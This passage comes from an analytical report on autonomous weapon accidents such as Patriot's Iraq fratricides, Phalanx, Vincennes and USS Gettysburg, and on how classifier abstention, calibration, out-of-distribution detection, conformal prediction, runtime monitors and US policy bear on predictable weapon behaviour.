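The US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask, so Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, no more missiles came. The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not much longer than before, and that similar incidents still happened in tests of new software, particularly when events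 did not follow the script.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is secret, but the published summary describes a largely automatic system suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

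About 60 Patriot units were in the area, so they had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If each of two million such observations had a one in a million chance of leading to a wrong shot, the expected number of wrong shots would be two, and the chance of at least one would be 86%. Ordinary trials are too small to detect an error rate that low.

Hawley traces the problem to the origin of the automatic mode, whose logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are more ambiguous. This change was a distribution shift, although the system used engineers' rules instead of machine learning. Hawley adds that the automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points where operators could influence a decision.

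Patriot's success rate depends on whether engagements of friendly aircraft are counted. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* claims that Patriot intercepted and destroyed all nine missiles it engaged. The Defense Science Board accepted eight of these as successes and called the ninth probable. Hawley counts 11 engagements, including the two friendly aircraft, which the Army's figure leaves out. By that count, 18% of Patriot's engagements were against the wrong object, even if it hit all nine missiles.

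The board recommended more operator control, better data sharing between air defence systems, safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the encrypted IFF mode. That mode had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board also lists a third incident, in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

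More operator control helps only if the operators can use it. After the accidents, Major General Michael Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over at the right moment. He also argues that a supervised system is in effect automatic if its crew is poorly trained. He still supports high automation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm human operators.

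### A missile that Patriot missed

Patriot's deadliest failure in the 1991 Gulf War came on 25 February, when an operating battery did not fire at an Iraqi Scud missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A 1992 US General Accounting Office report, cited in Ding's (2024) study of military software accidents, explains why the battery did not fire.

When Patriot detects a possible missile, it predicts where the object should appear next and looks for it in that area, called the "range gate". At Dhahran, a small rounding error in how the computer converted its clock time grew the longer the battery ran. After 100 hours the error was about a third of a second, which shifted the range gate by nearly 700 metres. The Scud was outside the gate, so the system found nothing to confirm its first detection.

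Patriot's designers had expected a mobile battery to run for only a few hours at a time. The longer running time at Dhahran was enough to make the matching process fail, even though the Scud had not changed its signature or used a decoy. Corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

### Phalanx guns in 1991 and 1996

On the same day as the Dhahran attack, the Phalanx gun on the American frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff and hit the battleship USS Missouri. Chaff consists of small reflective strips that ships release to confuse radar-guided missiles. Nobody was hurt. The official and journalistic accounts disagree about when the gun fired and whether it malfunctioned.

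GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, a Pentagon account, places the Jarrett-Missouri incident during a real attack, in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. Missouri had fired chaff, and Jarrett's gun, in automatic mode, "malfunctioned" and fired a short burst at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit his ship, one of which went through a thin metal wall into a guest cabin.

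TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* reports that the firing happened during a false alarm that afternoon, after Gloucester had left. Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well, and another British ship took the smoke as a sign of a missile launch. Missouri released chaff, which fell between the two American ships. Jarrett's gun, already in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired.

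TWZ's sequence seems more likely because it separates the two alarms and notes that the Silkworm was outside the range of Jarrett's gun. The Pentagon account was part of a study of soldiers' exposure to depleted uranium, for which the order of events at sea was less important. It does not explain the malfunction. The gun may have had a fault, or the chaff may have met its firing criteria. In the second case, repairing the gun would not have prevented another accident, and the crew would have needed a different rule for using automatic mode near friendly ships.

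On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in clear weather west of Hawaii, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri accidentally hit an American A-6 that was towing a target for the ship. The destroyer's crew were supposed to identify the aircraft before firing at the target behind it. Both aviators ejected, and the crew rescued them.

Japanese investigators attributed the downing of the Navy plane to human error rather than the mechanical failure blamed in early reports, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). They found that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to notice the mistake. The radar's role is less clear. The target was made of radar-reflecting material to make it easier to lock on to, but an aircraft also reflects radar.

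The crew's margin for error depends on the length of the tow cable, which American officials put at about 2.5 miles and a Japanese official at 100 metres, according to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, the target would have followed about 23 seconds behind on the longer cable, which would have given the crew time to wait for the aircraft to pass. On the shorter cable, the gap would have been only 0.6 seconds, and the crew would have had to rely on the gun to separate two objects close together.

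Japan temporarily banned live ammunition in exercises. Later versions of Phalanx have infrared and optical cameras that let the crew see what the gun is aiming at, but the cameras help only if someone checks them before the gun fires.

### The Exocets that hit Atlantic Conveyor

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at a group of British ships. An Exocet flies towards the expected position of its target, then switches on its radar and homes in on a ship it detects. The missiles hit Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship carrying helicopters and supplies, and 12 people died.

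A common explanation is that chaff drew the missiles away from the warships, and they then found the merchant ship. *Atlantic Conveyor*, an enthusiast's reconstruction, infers that the missiles had followed a false target near the frigate Ambuscade, passed behind the frigate and searched again. The aircraft carrier Hermes and Atlantic Conveyor were now ahead of them. Hermes was coming out of its own chaff with its bow towards the missiles. Atlantic Conveyor was turning and would have given the larger radar echo because its side was almost fully exposed.

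This is plausible, but the reconstruction relies on the ships' positions and witness accounts, because the missiles left no record of what their radars received. Chaff may have protected Ambuscade, hidden Hermes or done both, and Atlantic Conveyor's turn might have made it return the larger radar echo even without chaff around Hermes. If chaff did divert the missiles from one ship, they then went on to another.

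Official files might settle some of this. Visitors to the National Archives in London can read *Operation Corporate, Falklands Conflict* (1983), which holds the board of inquiry's submission. A second file there, *Operation Corporate, Falkland Conflict* (1982), holds some of the witness statements and is still closed. In 2012 the government also declassified an eight-page Ministry of Defence letter about the attack, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands*.

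### Sound data and a wrong reading: USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian IFF (identification friend or foe) code. Crew members had reported it as an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

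One operator had picked up a military code and associated it with the airliner, though it probably came from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and the captain had only minutes to decide. The investigation suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led people to distort the data on their displays. It recommended letting crews show altitude on the ship's large screens.

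This case is the best argument for letting a machine apply the rule. If the rule had required an aircraft to be descending before the ship could fire, a computer with the same data would have rejected the airliner as a target. But that condition would not have protected the Tornado, which met the criteria for a missile partly because it was descending.

Aircraft returning to land often resemble attackers because they descend towards a place their own side is defending. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg destroyed an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, but nobody died. The destroyed jet had been refuelling other aircraft and was descending towards its carrier, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

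TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile like those that Yemen's Houthi movement had fired at the carrier group that day. As with the Tornado 21 years earlier, a supervised system and its crew had mistaken a returning aircraft for an incoming missile. The Navy's investigation also criticised a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

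### Drones in Libya and Ukraine

Evidence about drones that recognise targets is much weaker, because most of it comes from manufacturers, governments and soldiers who have an interest in the result. Many of the drones in Ukraine that are described as autonomous fall outside the definition used here, because an operator chooses the target on a screen. Software then follows that object for the last part of the flight, in case jamming cuts the radio link.

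The best-known claim about a weapon choosing its own targets in combat comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. In 2021, the panel reported that forces allied with the Libyan government had used drones and autonomous weapons, such as the Turkish Kargu-2, against retreating fighters in 2020. It said the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The report doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 selected a target by itself or killed anybody. The manufacturer's chief executive said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button.

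In October 2023, the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military object and had been used on a small scale to attack targets without human oversight. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets itself. Neither claim comes from an independent source. Examining a captured drone's computer and camera doesn't show how often it selected its own targets in combat, or how well.

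Saker's claim may be compatible with Manson's view that automatic target recognition on drones has not succeeded so far, because a few successful strikes don't show that a weapon is reliable.

The most widely quoted hit rates come from a 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute. It estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An improvement that large is plausible when jamming defeats most manually flown drones. But the figure measures how often a drone reaches its target, not how often software would choose the right target by itself, and a drone could accurately follow a lorry it had mistaken for a tank.

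The Ukrainian drone director Ihor Matviyuk estimates that the technology recognizes fewer than half of the targets at the front. His estimate is more believable than most manufacturers' figures because it is unflattering, but it covers only missed targets. Judging a weapon that chooses its own targets also requires knowing how many civilian vehicles, decoys and friendly vehicles it passed, and how many of them it attacked.

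None of these accounts of drones describes a confirmed strike on the wrong object, but this is only slightly reassuring because such strikes would be hard to confirm. A drone that loses its link before impact may send back no picture of what it hit. Investigators would have to find the wreckage, often in territory the other side controls, and then work out whether a person or the software chose the target.

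### What so few cases can support

The British board had the Tornado's wreckage, its data recorder and witnesses from both countries, and it showed that the jet had met Patriot's criteria for a missile while the Patriot crew followed their rules. This one inquiry is enough to establish that a working system with an obedient crew can still strike the wrong target.

We can't estimate from these cases how often such strikes happen. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in Iraq were wrong, which would be consistent with a long-run share of anywhere from about 2% to 52% even if the 11 were a random sample. They were not, because they came from one war, with few enemy missiles and an unusual number of friendly flights. There is also no public count of how often Patriot correctly rejected a friendly aircraft.

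The selection of cases is also uneven. Allies and families press for answers when a weapon kills its own side's crews, but an inquiry may never mention a civilian driver hit behind enemy lines. Missed targets are even harder to find. The clock error at Dhahran became famous because the missile hit a barracks, and few people outside the Army might have heard of the error if the missile had landed in the desert.

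People could intervene in most of these accidents, so the cases don't show what the machine would have done alone. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence operators, examines the Patriot accidents alongside Iran Air 655 and the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. Such comparisons show that operators don't reliably prevent disasters, but not whether removing them would lead to more disasters or fewer, because that depends on how often people stop a wrong shot. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991, but these aren't enough to estimate a rate.

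Most of these weapons used rules that engineers had written, so the accidents are little guide to the unexpected features a neural network may learn. A broad target profile or a crowded sky would cause problems for a learned system too. In 2003, the Air Force could order an end to Patriot's independent firing, but operators cannot recall a munition once it has flown out of contact.

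## Can a weapon recognise that it is outside its limits?

Once a munition is out of contact, nobody can stop it from striking an object it has wrongly matched to a target, so any safeguard has to be on board. One such safeguard is abstention, in which a classifier gives no classification when its confidence is too low or the input is too unfamiliar. Abstention works well on objects like those in the training data but often fails on unfamiliar ones. Simple limits on where and when a weapon may strike are easier to check, but they don't help it distinguish a tank from a bus.

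### When abstaining is better than striking

Suppose a missed target causes 1 unit of harm and a wrongful strike causes 99. By the formula *F* / (*F* + *M*) given earlier, the weapon should strike only if the probability that the object is a target exceeds 99%.

This reasoning follows a rule that the engineer C. K. Chow published in 1970. Chow assigned abstention a penalty, *c*, expressed as a fraction of the penalty for an error. With two classes, the system chooses one only if that class's probability exceeds 1 − *c*, and otherwise abstains (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). If *c* is 0.2, the probability must exceed 80%.

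The same reasoning applies when one error is worse than the other. If the fuel and delay of another look carry a penalty of 0.2 units, the weapon in the example should strike when the probability that the object is a target is above 99.8%, dismiss the object when it is below 20%, and look again in between. The smaller the penalty, the more evidence the weapon needs to strike without looking again.

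The rule depends on the probabilities being right. Suppose a weapon gives each of 100 objects a probability of just over 99% of being a target, but only 60 of them are. Striking them all follows the rule exactly but causes 40 × 99 = 3,960 units of harm, 66 times the 60 units that holding fire would cause.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the system has the exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposed a separate threshold for each class to make up for errors in the estimated probabilities. A designer could then require a higher score for "tank" than for "radar", but only if they know beforehand that the software is more often wrong about tanks.

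### Calibration and what happens to it under a shift

A system is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the objects turn out to be targets. For example, 90% of the objects to which it gives a 90% chance of being a target should be targets. Calibration only describes an average. In the scoring example, where one object in a hundred is a target, software that reported 1% for every object would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it couldn't distinguish targets from other objects.

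Researchers usually measure the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps. For the weapon with 99% confidence and 60% accuracy, the error is 39 percentage points.

The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw outputs by one number that developers choose using held-out examples. In the earlier choice between a tank and a lorry, raw outputs of 2 and 0 gave the tank a score of 0.88. Dividing both by 2 lowers the score to 0.73 without changing the label.

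In 2017, Guo and colleagues showed that modern neural networks were often overconfident and that temperature scaling largely corrected this on familiar data. Two years later, Ovadia and colleagues found that such corrections were inadequate when the data shifted, and that ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, performed better. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarises both studies.

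Recent results on overhead images are less favourable to ensembles. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial scenes with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur added at five levels of severity. The networks averaged 84% accuracy on clean images.

| Added disturbance | Accuracy at level 3 | Accuracy at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
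| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |
| Cloud | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |

Confidence fell much less than accuracy. The average calibration error was about 4 percentage points on clean images, but under the heaviest cloud it ranged from 32 to 82 points, depending on the network. Temperature scaling based on clean images made no useful difference. Ensembles helped somewhat at level 3, but for one network they made calibration worse at level 5. A different type of classifier roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud, but tripled it on clean images.

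Lehmann and colleagues also tested abstention by discarding the 10% of each network's answers with the lowest confidence. This raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to zero as the disturbance grew, because many wrong answers had high confidence scores. A buyer could not solve the problem by choosing the network with the best calibration on clean images, since that ranking had almost no relation to the ranking under cloud.

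The clouds were artificial, the networks mostly classified land and scenes rather than vehicles, and the team retrained only the last step of each network. Other studies show that better training can help. The method in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) kept calibration error to 2.4% on a benchmark of medical images from different hospitals. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) corrected a driving system's confidence according to how densely the training data covered similar inputs. This worked better than ordinary corrections when the system moved from Boston to Singapore. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections could do more harm than good under severe shifts, but newer models still had smaller errors than older ones.

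Software therefore does not have to become overconfident when conditions change. But these researchers could confirm that their methods worked because they had correctly labelled examples from the new conditions. An armed force entering an unfamiliar region would have few or no such examples, so it couldn't tell whether the methods had worked for its own software.

### Confidence, distance and disagreement

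The simplest way to catch unfamiliar objects is to reject any match below a confidence limit. This offers no guarantee, because confidence only measures how well an object fits one known class relative to the others. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 image models with limits that let through 95% of familiar images. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also got through.

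Another method measures how far an input lies from the training data. In the earlier example, where targets score 3 on average, a limit of 6 would exclude the object that scored 8 and only about one real target in 740.

But an unfamiliar object may not register as distant from the known classes, because the network learns only the features that separate those classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Given a dog and an image from a familiar class, the distance measure rated the dog as less familiar only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network trained to distinguish tanks from lorries might similarly classify a tracked excavator as a tank.

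Developers can also train several models and program the weapon not to attack when they disagree. Disagreement indicates that the training data don't settle the answer. As the data grow, the models converge, so they can agree even about objects that none of them was trained on. Agreement between identical copies is no evidence that they are right. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, notes that the main worry about simultaneous failures in nuclear plants' digital controls is a software fault present in every copy. The established defence is to use different designs.

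### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction offers a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a developer sets aside 999 labelled examples and scores how badly each one fits its true label. To allow errors 1% of the time, the developer sets the limit at the 990th smallest score. For each new object, the software tries every label and keeps those whose scores are within the limit. It may keep "target", "non-target", both or neither, and the weapon strikes only if the software keeps "target" alone.

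The set of labels then includes the true one at least 99% of the time on average. This holds even for a poor model, which keeps both labels more often and so abstains more. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that the guarantee requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, which in practice means they come from the same distribution.

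Even when that condition holds, the guarantee can allow a large share of strikes to be wrong if targets are rare. If 100 of 10,000 objects are targets, a 1% error rate allows 100 mistakes on average, all of which could be non-targets labelled "target". With only 100 real targets, half or more of the strikes could then be wrong. Calibrating each class separately would reduce the permitted number of such mistakes only from 100 to 99.

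Changes in conditions remove the guarantee. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested conformal methods on seven engineering datasets. Their coverage was close to the intended level on familiar data, fell under mild shifts and collapsed under severe ones. A change in the mix of objects is enough to push coverage below the promised level if hard cases become more common, according to *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025).

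*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends collecting new calibration data for each setting. A hospital can do this, but an army would need several hundred correctly labelled objects from the area it is about to attack. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026), Siahkali, Verma and Gupta recovered some of the lost coverage with unlabelled data. Their method keeps more labels for each object, so a weapon using it would abstain more often.

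### Agreement between different sensors

A weapon with two kinds of sensor can hold fire when their readings conflict. An inflatable decoy, for example, may look like a tank to a camera but lack the heat of an engine. A real tank with a cold engine would produce the same conflict, so the weapon would not strike it either.

As with the SMArt 155 shell's combined criteria, both sensors may misidentify the same large, hot vehicle as a target. Agreement between the sensors therefore gives a numerical guarantee of accuracy only if testers have measured how often both fail together.

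Detecting when a system is outside its limits can be easier in civil aviation. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a learned system that uses a camera to keep an aircraft on a runway. Separate inertial, camera-based and GPS monitors check the system with conventional algorithms, and the aircraft slows or halts if necessary. All three monitors check the aircraft's position against a database of runways. A weapon's heat sensor and camera instead measure different proxies for "tank", and there is no database of tank locations to check them against.

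### Why no detector works for everything

Unlike the likelihood ratio test, a detector of unfamiliar inputs has a description of only the familiar objects. Li and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with familiar readings that average 0 and unfamiliar ones that average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector based only on the familiar readings has to look for both unusually high and unusually low values. If it is allowed to wrongly flag 5% of familiar readings, it catches 52% of the unfamiliar ones. A detector that looked only for high values would catch 64% at the same false-alarm rate, but it would miss almost all the unfamiliar readings if they averaged −2 instead.

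Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm that learns only from familiar data can, in general, approach the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar input as those data grow, if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Rocket launchers inside ordinary lorries are an extreme example of such overlap. Some of their impossibility results apply even without it.

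Fang and colleagues also show that detection is possible in theory when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) turned several of the negative results into positive ones by using a looser definition of success. A weapon designed to find ships could therefore probably learn to reject a picture of a forest, but rejecting an unfamiliar type of ferry that resembles a warship is much harder.

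Adding a "something else" class during training helps only with objects like the examples in that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "something else". It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Developers of a weapon should add buses, tractors and ambulances to the training set, but Zhou and colleagues consider it inevitable that radar recognition software will encounter types of object that were not in its training set.

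### The detector's own false alarms

An unfamiliarity detector also has a threshold that somebody has to choose. Suppose a detector passes 95% of familiar objects and 60% of unfamiliar ones, roughly the rates in the tests by Li and colleagues. In an area with 980 familiar objects and 20 unfamiliar ones, it would flag 49 familiar objects and 8 unfamiliar ones, and miss the other 12 unfamiliar objects. If the weapon examines a real target ten times and the detector's errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that it will wrongly flag the target at least once.

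A shift also changes these rates. After a snowfall, the detector might flag every vehicle, including tanks that the classifier still recognises correctly. It is hard to make a system both notice new conditions and keep working in them. When Li and colleagues trained a network to give low-confidence predictions for a wide range of strange images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, found that methods that update a network during use also struggled to recognise known classes accurately while rejecting unknown ones.

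### Independent limits on place, time and target type

Engineers can also leave the learned component unchanged and restrict what it may do, an approach called runtime assurance. In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system. A separate monitor checks whether this is safe and, if not, hands control to a simpler, verified controller. De Niza, Andersson and Moreno describe the monitors as small "enforcers", which check a component's outputs because its behaviour can't be determined at the design stage.

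The best-known example is the system that automatically pulls up an F-16 fighter about to hit the ground. It had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft by 2019, according to *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025). Developers are now extending the approach to machine-learning software. Shield AI (2025), an American defence company, said it was following an existing aviation standard to build a set of such monitors for its Hivemind autonomy software.

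On a weapon, the monitor could block any strike outside a set area or after a set time. Each check compares a measurement with a limit, so engineers can test it thoroughly or even prove that it works. If fog makes the learned component match every vehicle it detects, the monitor can't pick out the right one, but it confines the mistakes to places and times the commander accepted.

A limit on target type is simple only if engineers can express it as a measurement. A monitor could block an anti-ship weapon from attacking anything shorter than 60 metres, which would protect small fishing boats but not ferries. If the rule is "attack only warships", the monitor needs its own classifier, which has all the same problems as the weapon's classifier.

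The roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" checks each proposed strike against rules drawn from the law of war. In a 2009 simulation, it stopped a drone from attacking soldiers in a cemetery because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. But the simulation assumed that the drone could identify people and objects accurately. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that the robot and its governor classify such situations correctly, especially when fighters wear no uniforms.

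Position checks can also fail, because an enemy can jam or falsify satellite navigation. The FAA VAIL Project's *gcas introduction* explains that the ground-collision system switches itself off if it can't verify its sensor data, which leaves the pilot in control. A weapon's monitor has to block strikes instead whenever it can't confirm the weapon's position, because switching itself off would leave the learned component free to strike anywhere.

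Monitors simple enough to verify tend to perform poorly, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues call a major bottleneck in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). They derive conditions under which a monitor can use the learned component's outputs, which designers usually prohibit, without losing its safety guarantee. Their work concerns autonomous vehicles, which mainly have to avoid obstacles and can treat them all alike, whereas a weapon has to tell objects apart.

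### Too many refusals

A weapon that abstains too often is useless. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) makes this objection to Arkin's governor, calling it a bottleneck that could block many legitimate attacks. In the scoring example, if a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a miss, the weapon needs a score of about 4.6 to strike, and only 6% of targets score that high.

But the refusals come from weak evidence, which a lower threshold doesn't improve. Confining the search to the area with 10 targets and 90 other objects raises the share of targets the weapon can strike to 22%. With a sensor that separated the average scores of targets and non-targets by 6 points instead of 3, the weapon could strike 93% of targets over the whole area. If neither is possible, the commander can use another weapon or accept that this one isn't suitable for the task.

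Users may switch off a safeguard that gives false alarms. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported that US Air Force pilots quickly learned to ignore ground-collision warnings, or turned the systems off, because of false alarms. Designers of the later automatic system therefore required it not to interfere unless a collision was imminent. That system can wait until the last moment because the ground stays where the map shows it, but waiting doesn't necessarily help a weapon identify whether a vehicle is a tank.

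Armed forces could instead lock the settings. States already fit nuclear weapons with locks that prevent unauthorised firing, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes. A similar lock would stop a frustrated crew from disabling a monitor on a loitering munition, but it would also stop them from correcting a monitor that was wrong, such as one with an outdated map.

### Referring the decision to a person

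Referring flagged objects to an operator avoids some of these lost attacks but takes time. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that US law require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal strike. Commanders could waive the rule, and defences that have to react quickly would be exempt. At five seconds each, the 57 objects flagged in the earlier example would occupy one operator for nearly five minutes.

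Five seconds may prevent a purely reflexive approval, but it is seldom long enough to gather new evidence. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute and still did not find out that the aircraft was friendly.

The operator also needs a working link to the weapon. ARI points out that jammed communications are the strongest military argument for autonomy but also remove the human safeguard. When the link fails, the weapon follows whatever response its designers chose for a doubtful match. If that response is to hold fire, an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link and making its vehicles look unfamiliar, which gives commanders another reason to loosen the limits.

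## How can predictable behaviour be specified and tested?

Before an armed force can judge whether a weapon's limits are too tight or too loose, it has to state what the weapon should do, in which conditions, and how often it may fail. Testers then have to find out whether the weapon meets that standard without using it in combat.

### Reliable but unpredictable

Reliability is how often a system performs as specified under stated conditions. Predictability is how well people can anticipate what it will do in the conditions of its use. An anti-personnel mine that explodes 999 of the 1,000 times it should is highly reliable, but whoever lays it can't tell who will step on it. If three in ten of an old stock of artillery shells fail to explode, the shells are unreliable, but a gunner who fires 100 of them at an empty hillside knows roughly where they will land and that about 70 will explode.

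In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 report for UNIDIR, Arthur Holland Michel distinguished technical predictability, the extent to which a system performs in use as it did in tests, from operational predictability, the extent to which people can anticipate what it will do in a particular operation. Even if a Harpy recognised hostile radars as often over enemy territory as it did on the test range, its commander wouldn't know which radar would be transmitting when the weapon flew past, or who would be standing nearby. Testing can improve technical predictability, but operational predictability also depends on how long the weapon searches, how large an area it covers and what is in that area.

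The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order on the use of AI for US national security, defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions" and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. It doesn't define predictability, and a weapon could meet both definitions even if nobody could foresee its individual strikes.

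A specification therefore has to cover the operation as well as the weapon. For a munition designed to attack tanks, it might limit use to open country in daylight and allow the munition to strike at most one in 10,000 of the civilian vehicles it examines. It might also forbid any strike outside a set area or after 40 minutes, and require the munition to hold fire if it loses track of its position. One strike outside the area would prove a breach of the specification. The limit of one in 10,000 is harder to check, because neither a single wrong strike nor a short run without one proves whether the true rate is within the limit.

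### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US policy also called Directive 3000.09, requires realistic tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated against adversaries who adapt by using practicable countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator.

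The directive sets no maximum time or area. A weapon that searches a whole province for nine hours complies if its commander intended that.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships or occupied bases against sudden or mass attacks don't need this review if they target only objects. This exemption seems to cover Phalanx and Patriot, the systems behind most of the accidents described earlier, although the directive's testing rules still apply to them. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover mines.

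The 2012 version of the directive required these measures to "ensure" that weapons performed as described. The revised version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre (2023) called a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no number of tests can guarantee how a weapon will perform in the next attack. But the directive doesn't define "sufficient". It requires an official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, without giving a failure rate or confidence level. In its glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Two weapons with very different error rates could therefore both comply. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons.

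The White House memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report, reports that no new version had appeared by the end of that month. It also reports that US and Russian diplomats removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" from a draft international text, as does Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*.

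A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the policy's review process into law and add criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also set up a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses would be especially useful, because near misses are probably more common than wrong strikes and few appear in the public record of accidents. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the test office that would have to apply the criteria.

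Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, also ties reliability to conditions of use. It requires systems to perform within acceptable limits and calls for those limits to be reviewed and tested regularly, particularly when a system learns or enters a new context. Like the American directive, it doesn't define "acceptable" numerically. It states a general principle rather than listing, as the American directive does, the changes that send a weapon back to senior officials for approval.

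### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a weapon wrongly matches a share *p* of the non-targets it examines, and testers show it *n* different ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that it makes none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers can set this chance to 5% to find the highest *p* still compatible with an error-free test. This value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 error-free trials, testers can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 error-free trials, or 46,000 for 99% confidence.

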